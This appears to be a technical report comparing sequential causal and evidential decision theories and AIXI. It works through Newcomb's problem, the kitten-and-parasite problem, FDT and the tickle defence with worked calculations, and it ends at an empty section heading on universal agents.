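Sequential causal decision theory (SCDT) intervenes on the next action, while sequential action-evidential decision theory (SAEDT) conditions on it. Sequential policy-evidential decision theory (SPEDT) also conditions on π_{t+1:m}, the event that the agent follows π from step t + 1 to step m. "Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory" describes the choice between the two evidential theories as one between "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am".

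SPEDT needs a finite lifetime, because the probability of following a given policy exactly usually falls towards zero as the number of steps grows. At the last step there is no plan left to condition on, so SAEDT and SPEDT agree. (The paper puts this agreement at m = t + 1, but by its own recursion it holds at m = t.)

Bayes' rule shows what the plan contributes to SPEDT's prediction:

$$\mu(e_t\mid h\,a_t,\pi_{t+1:m})=\mu(e_t\mid h\,a_t)\;\frac{\mu(\pi_{t+1:m}\mid h\,a_te_t)}{\mu(\pi_{t+1:m}\mid h\,a_t)}$$

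Conditioning on the agent following its plan makes a percept more probable if the agent would be more likely than average to carry out the plan after receiving it. It seems, then, that an agent that dislikes rain could plan to do something wildly out of character whenever it rains, which would make rain improbable given that the agent follows its plan. Everitt and colleagues answer that most such policies are not time-consistent, because once it is raining, the strange action is usually not the best one and the agent would not take it.

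Their answer does not cover the case where the out-of-character action is the best thing to do in the rain. An SPEDT agent would then expect too little rain, even in a model with no hidden connection between the weather and the agent. SAEDT avoids this error, but Wyeth and Hutter call a rule of its kind somewhat short-sighted because the agent plans ahead without conditioning on the actions it intends to take later.

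### Why intervening on the plan changes nothing

A causal counterpart to SPEDT would intervene on all the planned actions instead of just the next one. Everitt and colleagues prove that it gives the same prediction for the next percept as SCDT. Intervening on every action from step t to step m deletes all the factors for those actions. To get the probability of eₜ alone, add up the probabilities of everything that could follow it:

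$$\mu(e_t\mid h,do(\pi_{t:m}))=\sum_{s}\mu(s\mid h)\sum_{e_{t+1:m}}\;\prod_{i=t}^{m}\mu(e_i\mid s,h_i\,\pi(h_i))$$

The final percept eₘ appears only in the final factor. Whatever came before, the probabilities of the possible final percepts add up to 1, so that factor drops out. The percept before it now appears only in the factor that has become the last, which drops out in the same way. Repeating this back to step t + 1 leaves

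$$\sum_{s}\mu(s\mid h)\,\mu(e_t\mid s,h\,\pi(h))=\mu(e_t\mid h,do(\pi(h)))$$

This is SCDT's prediction. For SPEDT, the factors do not drop out, because conditioning keeps the terms μ(aᵢ | s, hᵢ). These terms depend on the hidden state and on earlier percepts, so the later part of the product no longer sums to 1 and can change the probability of eₜ.

### Which actions count as evidence

Everitt and colleagues also expand each prediction over the possible hidden states:

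$$\text{SCDT:}\quad\sum_{s}\mu(s\mid h)\,\mu(e_t\mid s,h\,a_t)$$

$$\text{SAEDT:}\quad\sum_{s}\mu(s\mid h\,a_t)\,\mu(e_t\mid s,h\,a_t)$$

$$\text{SPEDT:}\quad\sum_{s}\mu(s\mid h\,a_t,\pi_{t+1:m})\,\mu(e_t\mid s,h\,a_t,\pi_{t+1:m})$$

SCDT and SAEDT use the same forecast of the percept for each hidden state and differ only in the probabilities they assign to the hidden states. In SPEDT, the plan affects both the forecast and these probabilities.

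The paper does not include AIXI in this comparison, and the derivation that follows is original. Treat each hidden state as one of AIXI's environments, with μ(s) as its starting weight. AIXI's updating rule makes the weight after the history h proportional to

$$\mu(s)\prod_{i<t}\mu(e_i\mid s,h_ia_i)$$

whereas SCDT's belief μ(s | h) is proportional to

$$\mu(s)\prod_{i<t}\mu(a_i\mid s,h_i)\,\mu(e_i\mid s,h_ia_i)$$

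Unlike the first expression, the second contains a factor for each past action. SAEDT multiplies by one more factor, μ(aₜ | s, h), for the action under consideration. SPEDT multiplies by that factor and by the probability that the agent carries out the rest of its plan. The four rules therefore form a sequence in which each includes all the factors of the one before it and adds at least one more.

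A problem about kittens makes the differences concrete. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and causes unpleasant symptoms. The agent has a 50 per cent chance of being infected. An infected agent pets a kitten with probability 0.8 and a healthy one with probability 0.2. In the authors' version, the agent learns whether it is infected as soon as it has chosen. Suppose instead that symptoms show up much later, and that the agent has petted one kitten and learned nothing about its health. An SCDT agent now believes that it has the parasite with probability

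$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8$$

AIXI stays at 0.5, because the uninformative percept was equally likely in both environments. The agent next considers petting a second kitten, while planning to pet a third.

| Rule | Actions that count as evidence | Probability of the parasite |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | None | 0.5 |
| SCDT | Past | 0.8 |
| SAEDT | Past and current | 0.94 |
| SPEDT | Past, current and planned | 0.98 |

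The best belief depends on where the figures 0.8 and 0.2 come from. If they describe how the parasite affects this agent, the agent's fondness for the first kitten was a symptom, and AIXI has ignored useful evidence. But an agent that computes its action from a fixed model and a fixed rule would do the same thing whether infected or healthy. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) makes this point about an older version of the problem, in which a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer. If everyone followed CDT or EDT, and the lesion affected neither their decision theory nor their beliefs, it could not affect who smoked. The observed link between the lesion and smoking must then come from people who decide in some other way. An agent that applied those people's rates to itself would make the same mistake as the sequence model that mistook its own guess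 for an expert's.

### How SCDT's own plan becomes evidence

SCDT treats an action as an intervention for one step only. The recursion intervenes on aₜ to predict eₜ, but when it predicts the next percept, it treats aₜ as evidence because aₜ is now part of the history. This has a consequence that looks odd for a causal theory, and its derivation is again original to this report.

Suppose that the symptoms appear one step after the agent decides whether to pet its first kitten, and that its second action makes no difference. The agent assigns probability 0.8 to falling ill if it pets the kitten and 0.2 if it does not, because it would hold those beliefs one step later. If illness is bad enough, SCDT recommends leaving the kitten alone, as EDT does. If the symptoms appeared immediately, SCDT would use 0.5 for both actions and recommend petting.

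If the agent intervened on its whole plan when predicting every later percept, the oddity would disappear, because the probability of illness would be 0.5 either way. This is consistent with the theorem above, which concerns only the next percept. However, the agent would be time-inconsistent. After petting the kitten, it would count the act as evidence, raise its probability of infection to 0.8, and perhaps pay for a doctor it had not planned to see. SCDT avoids this inconsistency by planning with the beliefs the agent will later have.

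AIXI has neither difficulty, because neither its planned nor its past actions change its beliefs. The same is true of the version of CDT that Meulemans and colleagues describe, in which only percepts change beliefs. So the result that CDT has a single extension depends on treating past actions as evidence, which a causal theorist could decline to do.

### What belongs in the hidden state

SCDT also depends on how the modeller draws the line between the hidden state and ordinary chance. Folding all the hidden states into a single state s₀, as in the extracted Newcomb environment, makes SCDT agree with SAEDT. Everitt and colleagues define the folded model by

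$$\mu'(s_0,h)=\sum_{s}\mu(s,h)$$

SCDT's prediction μ′(eₜ | s₀, h aₜ) then equals SAEDT's prediction, μ(eₜ | h aₜ). The two evidential rules do not change, because they use only the probabilities of actions and percepts, which folding preserves.

In the kitten problem, folding makes the model treat symptoms as a chance outcome instead of the effect of an existing infection. Suppose that every infected agent develops symptoms right after the second kitten and no healthy agent does. In the original model, an SCDT agent that has petted one kitten expects symptoms with probability 0.8 whether or not it pets another. In the folded model, it expects them with probability 0.94 if it pets another and 0.5 if it does not.

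A causal theorist can object that the folded model is false because it makes petting a cause of illness. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes an experiment that could, in principle, test this objection. The experimenter finds agents similar enough to the one in question, assigns them actions at random, and records what happens. The assignment must come from outside, so that no predictor could have foreseen it. Random petting would not change how many agents fall ill, so the folded model would fail the test. Watching agents choose for themselves could never reveal the error, because both models give the same probabilities to everything an observer sees. An evidential rule needs only those observations, so its model is easier to obtain.

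Sjölander's framework for single decisions partly resolves the open question of how to divide the uncertainty. Each variable is a function of its causes and a random error term. The error terms must be independent of one another, so anything that influences two variables must itself be a variable in the model. The parasite therefore belongs in the hidden state, because it influences both the petting and the symptoms, while luck that affects only the symptoms can stay outside. This rule helps a modeller who already knows the common causes, but an agent that has to learn its model from a single history of its own actions and percepts has no experiment to reveal them. Sjölander leaves repeated decisions to future work.

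### Copies of the same program

Even a complete list of causes would omit logical connections between an agent's action and its environment. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own source code, so the opponent defects if and only if the agent does. The choices match because two runs of the same deterministic program must give the same output, not because one choice causes the other. A causal graph has no arrow for this connection. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither their causal nor their evidential agents are fully physicalistic.

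Soares and Fallenstein work through the causal calculation. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. If the copy cooperates with probability p, then cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so CDT defects at every value of p. The calculation gives weight to outcomes in which the two programs act differently, although these are impossible.

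The difficulty gets worse when an agent makes decisions at different times. Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite its own program before someone copies it, and the copies will then play each other. Before the copying, CDT recommends a rewrite that makes the agent cooperate, because the rewrite causes both copies to cooperate. After the copying, the agent has the same preferences, but CDT recommends against the same rewrite because each copy treats the other's decision as independent of its own. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that maximising expected utility does not determine the best action without a method for working out what would happen if the agent acted differently.

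An evidential agent can capture part of the connection by treating the shared program as the hidden state. Its own choice is then evidence about the program, and so about the copy. But the agent's choice can't match the copy's perfectly in this model, because action positivity requires each of the agent's actions to have positive probability under every hidden state, whereas the copy's move depends on the program alone.

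### Intervening on the policy behind a decision

Mechanised causal graphs add a node for the agent's policy. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* pairs each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable that determines how the ordinary variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's policy, or decision rule, written D̃. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from D̃ to D. Another runs from D̃ to the mechanism of the prediction, because the prediction depends on how the agent decides.

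Intervening on the decision, do(D), cuts the arrow from D̃ to D, so the prediction doesn't change and the agent takes both boxes. Intervening on the rule, do(D̃), changes both the decision and the prediction, so the agent takes one box. Conditioning on D also leads to one-boxing, because the decision is evidence about the rule, which affects the prediction.

This is consistent with the theorem that intervening on a policy adds nothing to intervening on the next action, because Everitt and colleagues' graph has no node for the policy. In their notation, do(π) sets each action separately and cuts the arrows that lead into it, leaving the hidden state's probability unchanged. By contrast, do(D̃) intervenes on something causally earlier than the actions, which the predictor may have examined.

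When both boxes are transparent, the agent must evaluate rules without conditioning on what it has seen in order to take one box, a feature called updatelessness. Choosing a rule instead of an action is not enough, because if the agent has already conditioned on seeing the million, a rule that takes both boxes still looks better by a thousand dollars. SPEDT considers whole policies but is not updateless, because it conditions on the history so far.

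Analysing the prisoner's dilemma between copies also requires deciding what an intervention on the rule would change. On the physical reading, the intervention changes how the source code compiles in one machine but not in the twin's. On the logical reading, it changes how that code compiles everywhere, so the twin changes too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) recommends acting as the agent would like every instance of its decision procedure to act. In a mechanised graph, FDT amounts to an updateless intervention on the rule under the logical reading.

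| Operation on the graph | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Game against a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the decision (EDT) | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Intervene on the decision (CDT) | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Intervene on the rule, physical reading | One box | One box | Defect |
| Intervene on the rule, logical reading (FDT) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

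FDT gets the best result in every column, but *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* identifies a serious gap in it. No theory yet explains how an agent could learn from evidence what would happen if a program compiled differently everywhere at once. Nobody can run that experiment, though an experimenter can assign actions or rules to agents at random and record what follows. The paper suggests that an updateless form of EDT, which conditions on the rule instead of intervening on it, is probably an adequate substitute. It needs only observational data and seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers think may not be well defined.

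Sjölander goes back a step further and adds a variable for the decision theory that the agent follows. He asks which theory a policy-maker should promote, for instance through education, to give a population the highest average utility. In his model of Newcomb's problem, CDT agents take both boxes and EDT agents take one, provided that the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which moving the population from EDT to CDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. CDT agents gain the small prize x and lose the large prize z with an extra probability of Δ, so they do better when

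$$\Delta<\frac{x}{z}$$

With the usual prizes, the threshold for Δ is one in a thousand. If the predictor looks only at traits that the policy-maker's intervention cannot change, such as age, then Δ is zero and CDT wins. If the predictor can detect how people reason, Δ may be close to 1 and EDT wins by a wide margin. Two-boxers who advise people to develop a one-boxing disposition in advance can accept this result.

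## What the three sequential rules choose in worked problems

Everitt and colleagues programmed SCDT, SAEDT and SPEDT and ran them on five small problems, three based on Newcomb's problem and two on the kitten and the parasite. In the problems with only one choice, the rules reduce to ordinary CDT and EDT, so in Newcomb's problem SCDT takes two boxes and both evidential rules take one. The other problems add an earlier step in which the agent can look into the box, sign a contract or see a doctor. Unless stated otherwise, the Newcomb figures below assume that the agent starts with even odds that the opaque box is full and that the predictor errs 1 per cent of the time.

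### Looking into the box

At step 1, the agent either looks into the opaque box or leaves it closed. Looking costs nothing, and under the model the box is equally likely to be full or empty. At step 2, the agent takes one box or two. The table gives the value of each policy under each rule.

| Policy | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
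| Look, then take two | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take two | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |

The rules already diverge in the first row. Looking is no evidence about the contents, so an SAEDT agent expects to see the million half the time. SPEDT also conditions on the plan to take one box whatever the agent sees. In the model, an agent with a full box carries out this plan with probability 0.99 and an agent with an empty box with probability 0.01, so

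$$P(\text{full}\mid\text{look, then one box})=\frac{0.5\times0.99}{0.5\times0.99+0.5\times0.01}=0.99$$

That makes the policy worth 990,000, as much as taking the closed box.

But the policy is not time-consistent, so SPEDT cannot recommend it. Once the agent has seen the contents, all three rules recommend taking both boxes for the extra thousand, as AIXI does. Looking therefore leads to the second row, which is worth 501,000 under SAEDT and 11,000 under SPEDT. Both evidential rules instead recommend leaving the box closed and taking only that box, which is worth 990,000. Under SCDT, looking makes no difference to the value, because the agent takes both boxes either way. AIXI's values match SCDT's if AIXI gives equal weight to "always full" and "always empty" and none to any other program.

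In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells considers a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time and finds that an evidentialist would pay up to $799,000 not to look inside the box before choosing. This figure follows from SPEDT, which values one-boxing without looking at $900,000 and looking and then taking both boxes at $101,000. An agent following SAEDT would pay at most $399,000, because SAEDT gives an agent that looks an even chance of seeing the million. Wells notes that such payments violate a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good, which says that it is always rational to gather free evidence before deciding.

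SPEDT's value of 11,000 depends on the model's questionable prediction that an agent that sees the million will leave the thousand behind 99 per cent of the time. None of the three rules would do that. If the model instead predicted that agents nearly always take both boxes after looking, whatever they see, the plan to do so would carry no information about the contents. SPEDT would then value that plan at 501,000, as SAEDT does, but would still leave the box closed.

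### Signing a contract

In another version, the agent can pay $300,000 at step 1 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it later takes both boxes. Signing changes the prediction to one-boxing, so the million is certain to be in the box. After signing, taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $999,000, before subtracting the contract's price.

| Policy | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
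| Sign, take one box | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Sign, take two | 699,000 | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Refuse, take two | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

SCDT signs the contract and then takes one box, since the fine for taking both is larger than the prize in the transparent box. The evidential rules refuse to sign because they would take one box anyway. For them, the contract only raises the probability of the million from 0.99 to 1, which adds 10,000 in expected value.

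SCDT's decision depends on p, the probability it initially assigns to the box being full. Refusing the contract and taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so SCDT signs only when p is below 0.699. If p is 0.5, it would pay up to 499,000 for the contract. But an SCDT agent that knows it takes both boxes, and trusts the predictor to know this too, should start with p near 0.01. It would then pay up to 989,000.

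Timing also matters, because signing could not affect the box's contents if the predictor had already filled it. An SCDT agent would then value signing and taking one box at 500,000 − 300,000 = 200,000, and would refuse to sign. AIXI can represent the same distinction because its environment models let an action change later percepts.

### Petting the kitten

The one-shot kitten problem uses the same probabilities as before. An agent has an even chance of being infected, and infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8, compared with 0.2 for healthy agents. Petting adds 1 to the agent's utility, and illness subtracts 10.

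| | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 |
| Don't pet | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5 |

EDT leaves the kitten alone and CDT pets it. Petting corresponds to the extra thousand dollars, since it adds 1 whether or not the agent has the parasite. Everitt and colleagues included the problem to counter the impression that EDT is generally the better theory.

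### Seeing a doctor first

In the two-step version, the agent first chooses whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 and removes any parasite. If it doesn't go, an infected agent falls ill at once with probability 0.8 and otherwise meets a kitten, while a healthy agent always meets one. The probabilities of petting and the payoffs are the same as before.

Neither evidential rule would pet the kitten, so each compares −4 for the doctor with the value of staying away and not petting. Under SAEDT, the probability of immediate illness is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the agent meets a kitten and leaves it alone, the probability that it is infected is

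$$\frac{0.5\times0.2\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2\times0.2+0.5\times1\times0.8}=\frac{1}{21}$$

Staying away is therefore worth

$$0.4\times(-10)+0.6\times\Big(-\frac{10}{21}\Big)=-\frac{30}{7}\approx-4.29$$

and SAEDT goes to the doctor.

SPEDT conditions on the whole plan from the start. This reduces the probability of immediate illness to 10/31, so staying away is worth −110/31, or about −3.55, and SPEDT avoids the doctor. Everitt and colleagues explain that the agent would not pet a kitten if it met one, and that SPEDT counts this as evidence of good health. (Their appendix has two misprints here. It gives 20/31 for 10/31 at one point, and it describes the agent as relying on the fact that it "would pet the cat".)

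SPEDT's answer turns out to depend on an action that does nothing. The recalculation that follows is original. Every history in the model has a second action, even when the agent is already ill and has nothing left to decide. The paper gives the idle action named in the plan a probability of 1/2. SPEDT conditions on this action along with the rest of the plan, so its probability affects the result. Call that probability q. An agent that stays away can follow the plan in three ways:

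| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| Infected, falls ill at once, takes the planned idle action | 0.5 × 0.8 × q = 0.4q |
| Infected, meets a kitten, does not pet it | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| Healthy, meets a kitten, does not pet it | 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4 |

The first two end in illness, so the value of staying away is

$$-10\times\frac{0.4q+0.02}{0.4q+0.42}=-\frac{2q+0.1}{0.2q+0.21}$$

With q = 0.5, this expression gives the published value of −110/31. The expression equals −4 when 2q + 0.1 = 0.8q + 0.84, so q = 0.74/1.2, or about 0.62. SPEDT goes to the doctor when q is above that.

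| q | Value of staying away | SPEDT's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2.00 | Stay away |
| 0.5 | −3.55 | Stay away |
| 0.8 | −4.59 | Doctor |
| 1 | −5.12 | Doctor |

Setting q to 1 has the same effect as removing the idle action from the model. The plan is then slight evidence of infection. An infected agent carries it out with probability 0.84, mostly because it never meets a kitten, and a healthy one with probability 0.8.

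The paper's explanation fits q = 0.2 better. If an infected agent would turn down a kitten with probability 0.2 and a healthy one with probability 0.8, an agent that learns it would turn one down has a 20 per cent chance of being infected, and staying away is worth −2. But SPEDT conditions only on actions in the history that actually occurs, so it has no term for what an agent would have done with a kitten it never met.

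The idle action also brings back the problem of the agent that plans to act out of character whenever it rains. Time-consistency does not rule out such a plan here, because both idle actions are equally good and the policy may specify either. Suppose one idle action has probability 0.8 and the other 0.2. The agent goes to the doctor if its policy specifies the probable action and stays away if it specifies the improbable one. Both policies are optimal and time-consistent.

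Everitt and colleagues report that an SCDT agent sees the doctor, but do not show the calculation. An agent that stays away and meets a kitten is infected with probability 0.1/0.6 = 1/6, so petting is worth 1 − 10/6 = −2/3. Staying away is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−2/3) = −4.4, which is worse than the −4 from seeing the doctor.

### When the illness comes later

In these kitten problems, the illness never comes later than the percept that follows petting. The previous section showed that SCDT counts the petting as evidence if the symptoms come a step later. Another original calculation puts payoffs on that case. Suppose that petting is worth 1 immediately, that an infected agent loses 10 at the next step whatever it does then, and that nothing in between reveals whether it is infected. Taken literally, SCDT's recursion gives

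$$V(\text{pet})=1-10\times\mu(\text{infected}\mid\text{pet})=1-10\times0.8=-7$$

$$V(\text{don't pet})=0-10\times\mu(\text{infected}\mid\text{don't pet})=0-10\times0.2=-2$$

SCDT therefore refuses to pet. If the intervention stays in force, the probability of infection remains 0.5:

$$V(\text{pet})=1-10\times0.5=-4,\qquad V(\text{don't pet})=0-10\times0.5=-5$$

AIXI calculates this way, so it pets the kitten if it gives equal weight to an "infected" and a "healthy" environment.

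The literal SCDT values equal the EDT values. They also match in Newcomb's problem if the agent chooses at step 1 and opens the boxes at step 2. SCDT then values one-boxing at 990,000 and two-boxing at 11,000, so it takes one box. Few causal theorists would want the choice to depend on how soon the boxes are opened. Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, finds a similar mismatch between how causal theorists usually value present acts and how they value future ones, and suggests a version of CDT that removes it.

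Keeping the intervention in force can also lead to losses. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz discusses a bet adapted from an example of Ahmed's. The agent must bet after choosing its boxes but before learning what was in them. Betting that the predictor was right wins 25 or loses 75, and betting that it was wrong wins 75 or loses 25. Suppose an agent has taken both boxes in the standard problem and now faces this bet. If it counts its choice as evidence, it is 99 per cent sure that the predictor was right, so betting that the predictor was right is worth 0.99 × 25 − 0.01 × 75 = 24. An AIXI agent with equal weights on "always full" and "always empty" still gives the predictor a 50 per cent chance of being right. It therefore bets that the predictor was wrong, expecting to gain 25, but loses 24 on average.

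AIXI could learn from losing such bets, but it would still lose the first one. SCDT correctly treats a completed action as evidence when making a new decision, but it is wrong to use the updated belief to evaluate the original action.

### Does the better rule win?

Everitt and colleagues propose judging decision theories by whether they win, meaning whether they get the most utility, even if this requires choices that look crazy. By this standard, they say, one-boxing wins in Newcomb's problem and petting wins in the kitten problem. Each theory therefore does badly in one family of problems, and they conclude that neither is the final answer.

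These two verdicts rely on different comparisons.

| Comparison | Newcomb's problem | Kitten problem |
|---|---|---|
| Average result among agents that choose each act | One box: 990,000 against 11,000 | Not petting: −2 against −7 |
| Average result of each act with the same mix of hidden states | Two boxes: 501,000 against 500,000 | Petting: −4 against −5 |

The first row contains the evidential values and the second the causal ones. Neither row favours both one-boxing and petting. Wells makes a related objection to one-boxers who appeal to expected winnings, arguing that the average return they mean is the evidential expected value, so the appeal assumes what it should prove.

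Judging the two problems differently makes more sense if the judgement is about decision rules. A predictor studies how the agent decides, so an agent with a different rule would find different contents in the box, whereas changing an agent's rule would not cure it of a parasite. The models used to test the rules leave out this difference. In both problems, a hidden state influences an action and a percept, and the tempting action is more common in the bad state. A rule that receives only the model can therefore distinguish a predictor from a parasite only by the model's numerical values.

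The criterion also has an awkward result when the agent can look into the box. Everitt and colleagues describe the winning behaviour as taking one box and being indifferent to looking. An agent that looked would then have to leave behind a thousand dollars it could see, or take only a box it could see was empty. Wells calls a theory that recommends this "the insane theory", and points out that its followers would still be richer than evidentialists who pay to keep the box closed.

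### The causal reply

Causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem rewards a disposition to take one box, not the choice itself. Lewis argues in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to be had by the time they chose. He prefers to call the riches "pre-rewarded", since the irrational choice does not cause them.

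Lewis then asks whether one-boxers must at least accept that a predictor could arrange for rational people to end up poor, and concludes that they need not. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave the million only for people who make the choice that EDT calls irrational. Whether that choice were one-boxing or two-boxing, making it would be a sign of the million, so EDT would recommend it. If EDT were indifferent, the predictor would never leave the million, and EDT would prefer both boxes for the extra thousand. The announcement contradicts itself in every case, so an evidentialist, unlike a two-boxer, can never expect the irrational choice to pay better. Lewis regarded the dispute as a standoff.

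Wells tries to construct a fair game in which evidentialists end up poorer. A coin toss decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent may take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. After the toss, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay and sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the forecast is that the agent will take it for free, and off if the box holds the bill and the forecast is that the agent will pay. In the other two cases, a second coin toss sets the light. The agent can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

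An evidentialist who has seen whether the light is on prefers to pay for the box either way. If the light is on, paying is evidence that the forecast was "pay", in which case the box must hold the cheque. If it is off, taking the box for free is evidence that the forecast was "free", in which case the box must hold the bill. An evidentialist who foresees this preference pays $2,000 to avoid looking, then takes the box for free and loses an average of $1,000 a round, while a causalist looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000. Everyone has the same chance of getting the cheque, so unequal opportunities cannot explain the difference.

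Of the two evidential rules, SPEDT behaves like this evidentialist. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, it values looking and then paying at −2,000, against −1,000 for choosing without looking. SAEDT does worse. If its model starts with even odds on the forecast, it values looking at about −390, because it does not yet count the later payment as evidence about the light. So it looks, pays for the box and loses $2,000 a round. The SAEDT and SPEDT figures are original calculations from Wells's probabilities.

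Arif Ahmed disputes the argument in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He contends that the example could describe any of four decision problems and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. He also offers a case in which causalists have the same opportunities and end up poorer. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Weatherson reports Ahmed's objection that, at the first step, the two agents have different evidence about what they will do at the second. Weatherson replies that the same is true of one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, so the objection would also defeat the original argument against CDT.

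His own example avoids the difficulty. A player sees the result of a coin toss and says "Up" or "Down" to a demon, who has predicted the player's strategy and tries to guess the toss. Everyone should say "Up" after heads. After tails, an EDT agent says "Down", which reveals to the demon how the coin landed. That agent gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. An agent following Gallow's version of CDT says "Up" in both cases, so the demon has to guess. The four equally likely payoffs are 40, 400, 40 and 28, an average of 127.

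But if the payoff of 400 were instead less than 60, EDT would have the higher average. That payoff is possible only after heads, when both theories recommend "Up", so it doesn't affect the choice on which they differ. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists cannot consistently use arguments from winning, and suspects the same is true of any theory that evaluates a choice only by what can still happen.

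A causalist could keep a link between rationality and riches by comparing acts under equal conditions. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer proposes asking how much another act would have earned in the long run that the agent expects to face. In the kitten problem, agents who pet are infected 80 per cent of the time. At that rate, petting averages −7 and not petting would average −8. Agents who don't pet are infected 20 per cent of the time and average −2, but would have averaged −1 by petting. Petting therefore does better at both infection rates. The test has a problem when a predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time puts $100 behind whichever of two doors the agent is not expected to choose. Each door then earns $20 on average, while the other would have earned $80, so both choices fail the test. The dialogue goes on to look for a better way to equalise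 opportunities.

### The tickle defence

Evidentialists have an answer to the kitten problem that does not give up EDT. If the parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, an infected agent should be able to notice the fondness before it acts. This "tickle" already contains the bad news, and petting adds nothing to it. In symbols,

$$P(\text{infected}\mid\text{pet, tickle})=P(\text{infected}\mid\text{tickle})$$

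Suppose 80 per cent of infected agents and 20 per cent of healthy ones feel an urge to pet the kitten, and the parasite affects the choice only through this urge. An agent that notices the urge is 80 per cent likely to be infected whatever it does next, so petting is worth −7 and not petting −8. Without the urge, petting is worth −1 and not petting −2. EDT pets the kitten either way. In the sequential framework, the urge would be an earlier percept, and SAEDT and SCDT would agree on whether to pet.

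SPEDT would agree with them only once the agent had checked for the urge. Suppose that, under the model, the agent acts on its feelings 99 per cent of the time. Before the agent checks, SPEDT conditions on the plan to pet the kitten whether or not it finds the urge. An agent with the urge is far more likely to carry out this plan, so SPEDT puts the probability of infection at 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.79. It would therefore pay up to 7.94 for a cure worth 5.

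Ellery Eells extended the defence to cases without a physical sensation. He argued that whatever makes a rational agent choose as it does must work through its beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires therefore has all the relevant evidence before it acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis and John Pollock objected that a decision theory should also guide agents that lack this self-knowledge or do not choose from their beliefs and desires alone. Paul Horwich added that an agent may know its beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce its choice.

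Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation raises a different problem. The agent becomes more confident of choosing whichever act currently looks better, and the correlation between act and prediction vanishes only as the agent becomes certain what it will do. Let g be the amount by which one-boxing raises the probability of the million, compared with two-boxing. At first g is large, so the undecided agent moves towards one-boxing. As it becomes more certain, g shrinks. At g = 0.001 the two acts are equally good, and deliberation stops with the agent almost, but not completely, certain that it will take one box.

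Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the agent has no reason to stop deliberating when the acts tie, because it may still have more to learn about its own attitudes. In his model, g keeps shrinking as the agent reflects, however uncertain it still is about its choice. The agent may lean towards taking one box at first, but once g falls below 0.001 it starts to lean towards taking both, and eventually becomes certain that it will.

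EDT needs much less introspection to pet the kitten than to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In the kitten problem, g is the amount by which petting raises the probability of infection, and it starts at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Since illness has utility −10 and petting has utility 1, EDT pets once g falls below 0.1. In Newcomb's problem with a 99 per cent accurate predictor, g has to fall from 0.98 to below 0.001 before EDT takes both boxes.

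If introspection goes far enough in both problems, EDT makes the same choices as CDT, and evidentialists can no longer claim that their theory wins the million. To pet the kitten and still take one box, an agent must be able to notice most of what the parasite does to it, but not what the predictor knows about it. Huttegger accepts that this can happen. His reconciliation covers only agents who act "with integrity", meaning that their choices depend only on their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they endorse. An agent who thinks the predictor understands its decisions better than it does itself may not meet this condition.

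In the models of Everitt and colleagues, the agent cannot access the hidden state, so a complete tickle is impossible by definition. This assumption is natural for a program whose source code someone else has read, but harder to justify for the parasite.

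## Universal agents that predict their own actions

Everitt and colleagues gave each agent a finished model of the world, including probabilities for the agent's own actions. A universal agent starts without such a model, so to use its actions as evidence, it must learn from a single history how it tends to act and how its actions relate to everything else. Several agents proposed since 2023 do at least part of this. They differ in whether the agent's actions change its beliefs about the world and whether it plans its later actions or only predicts them.

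### Joint AIXI

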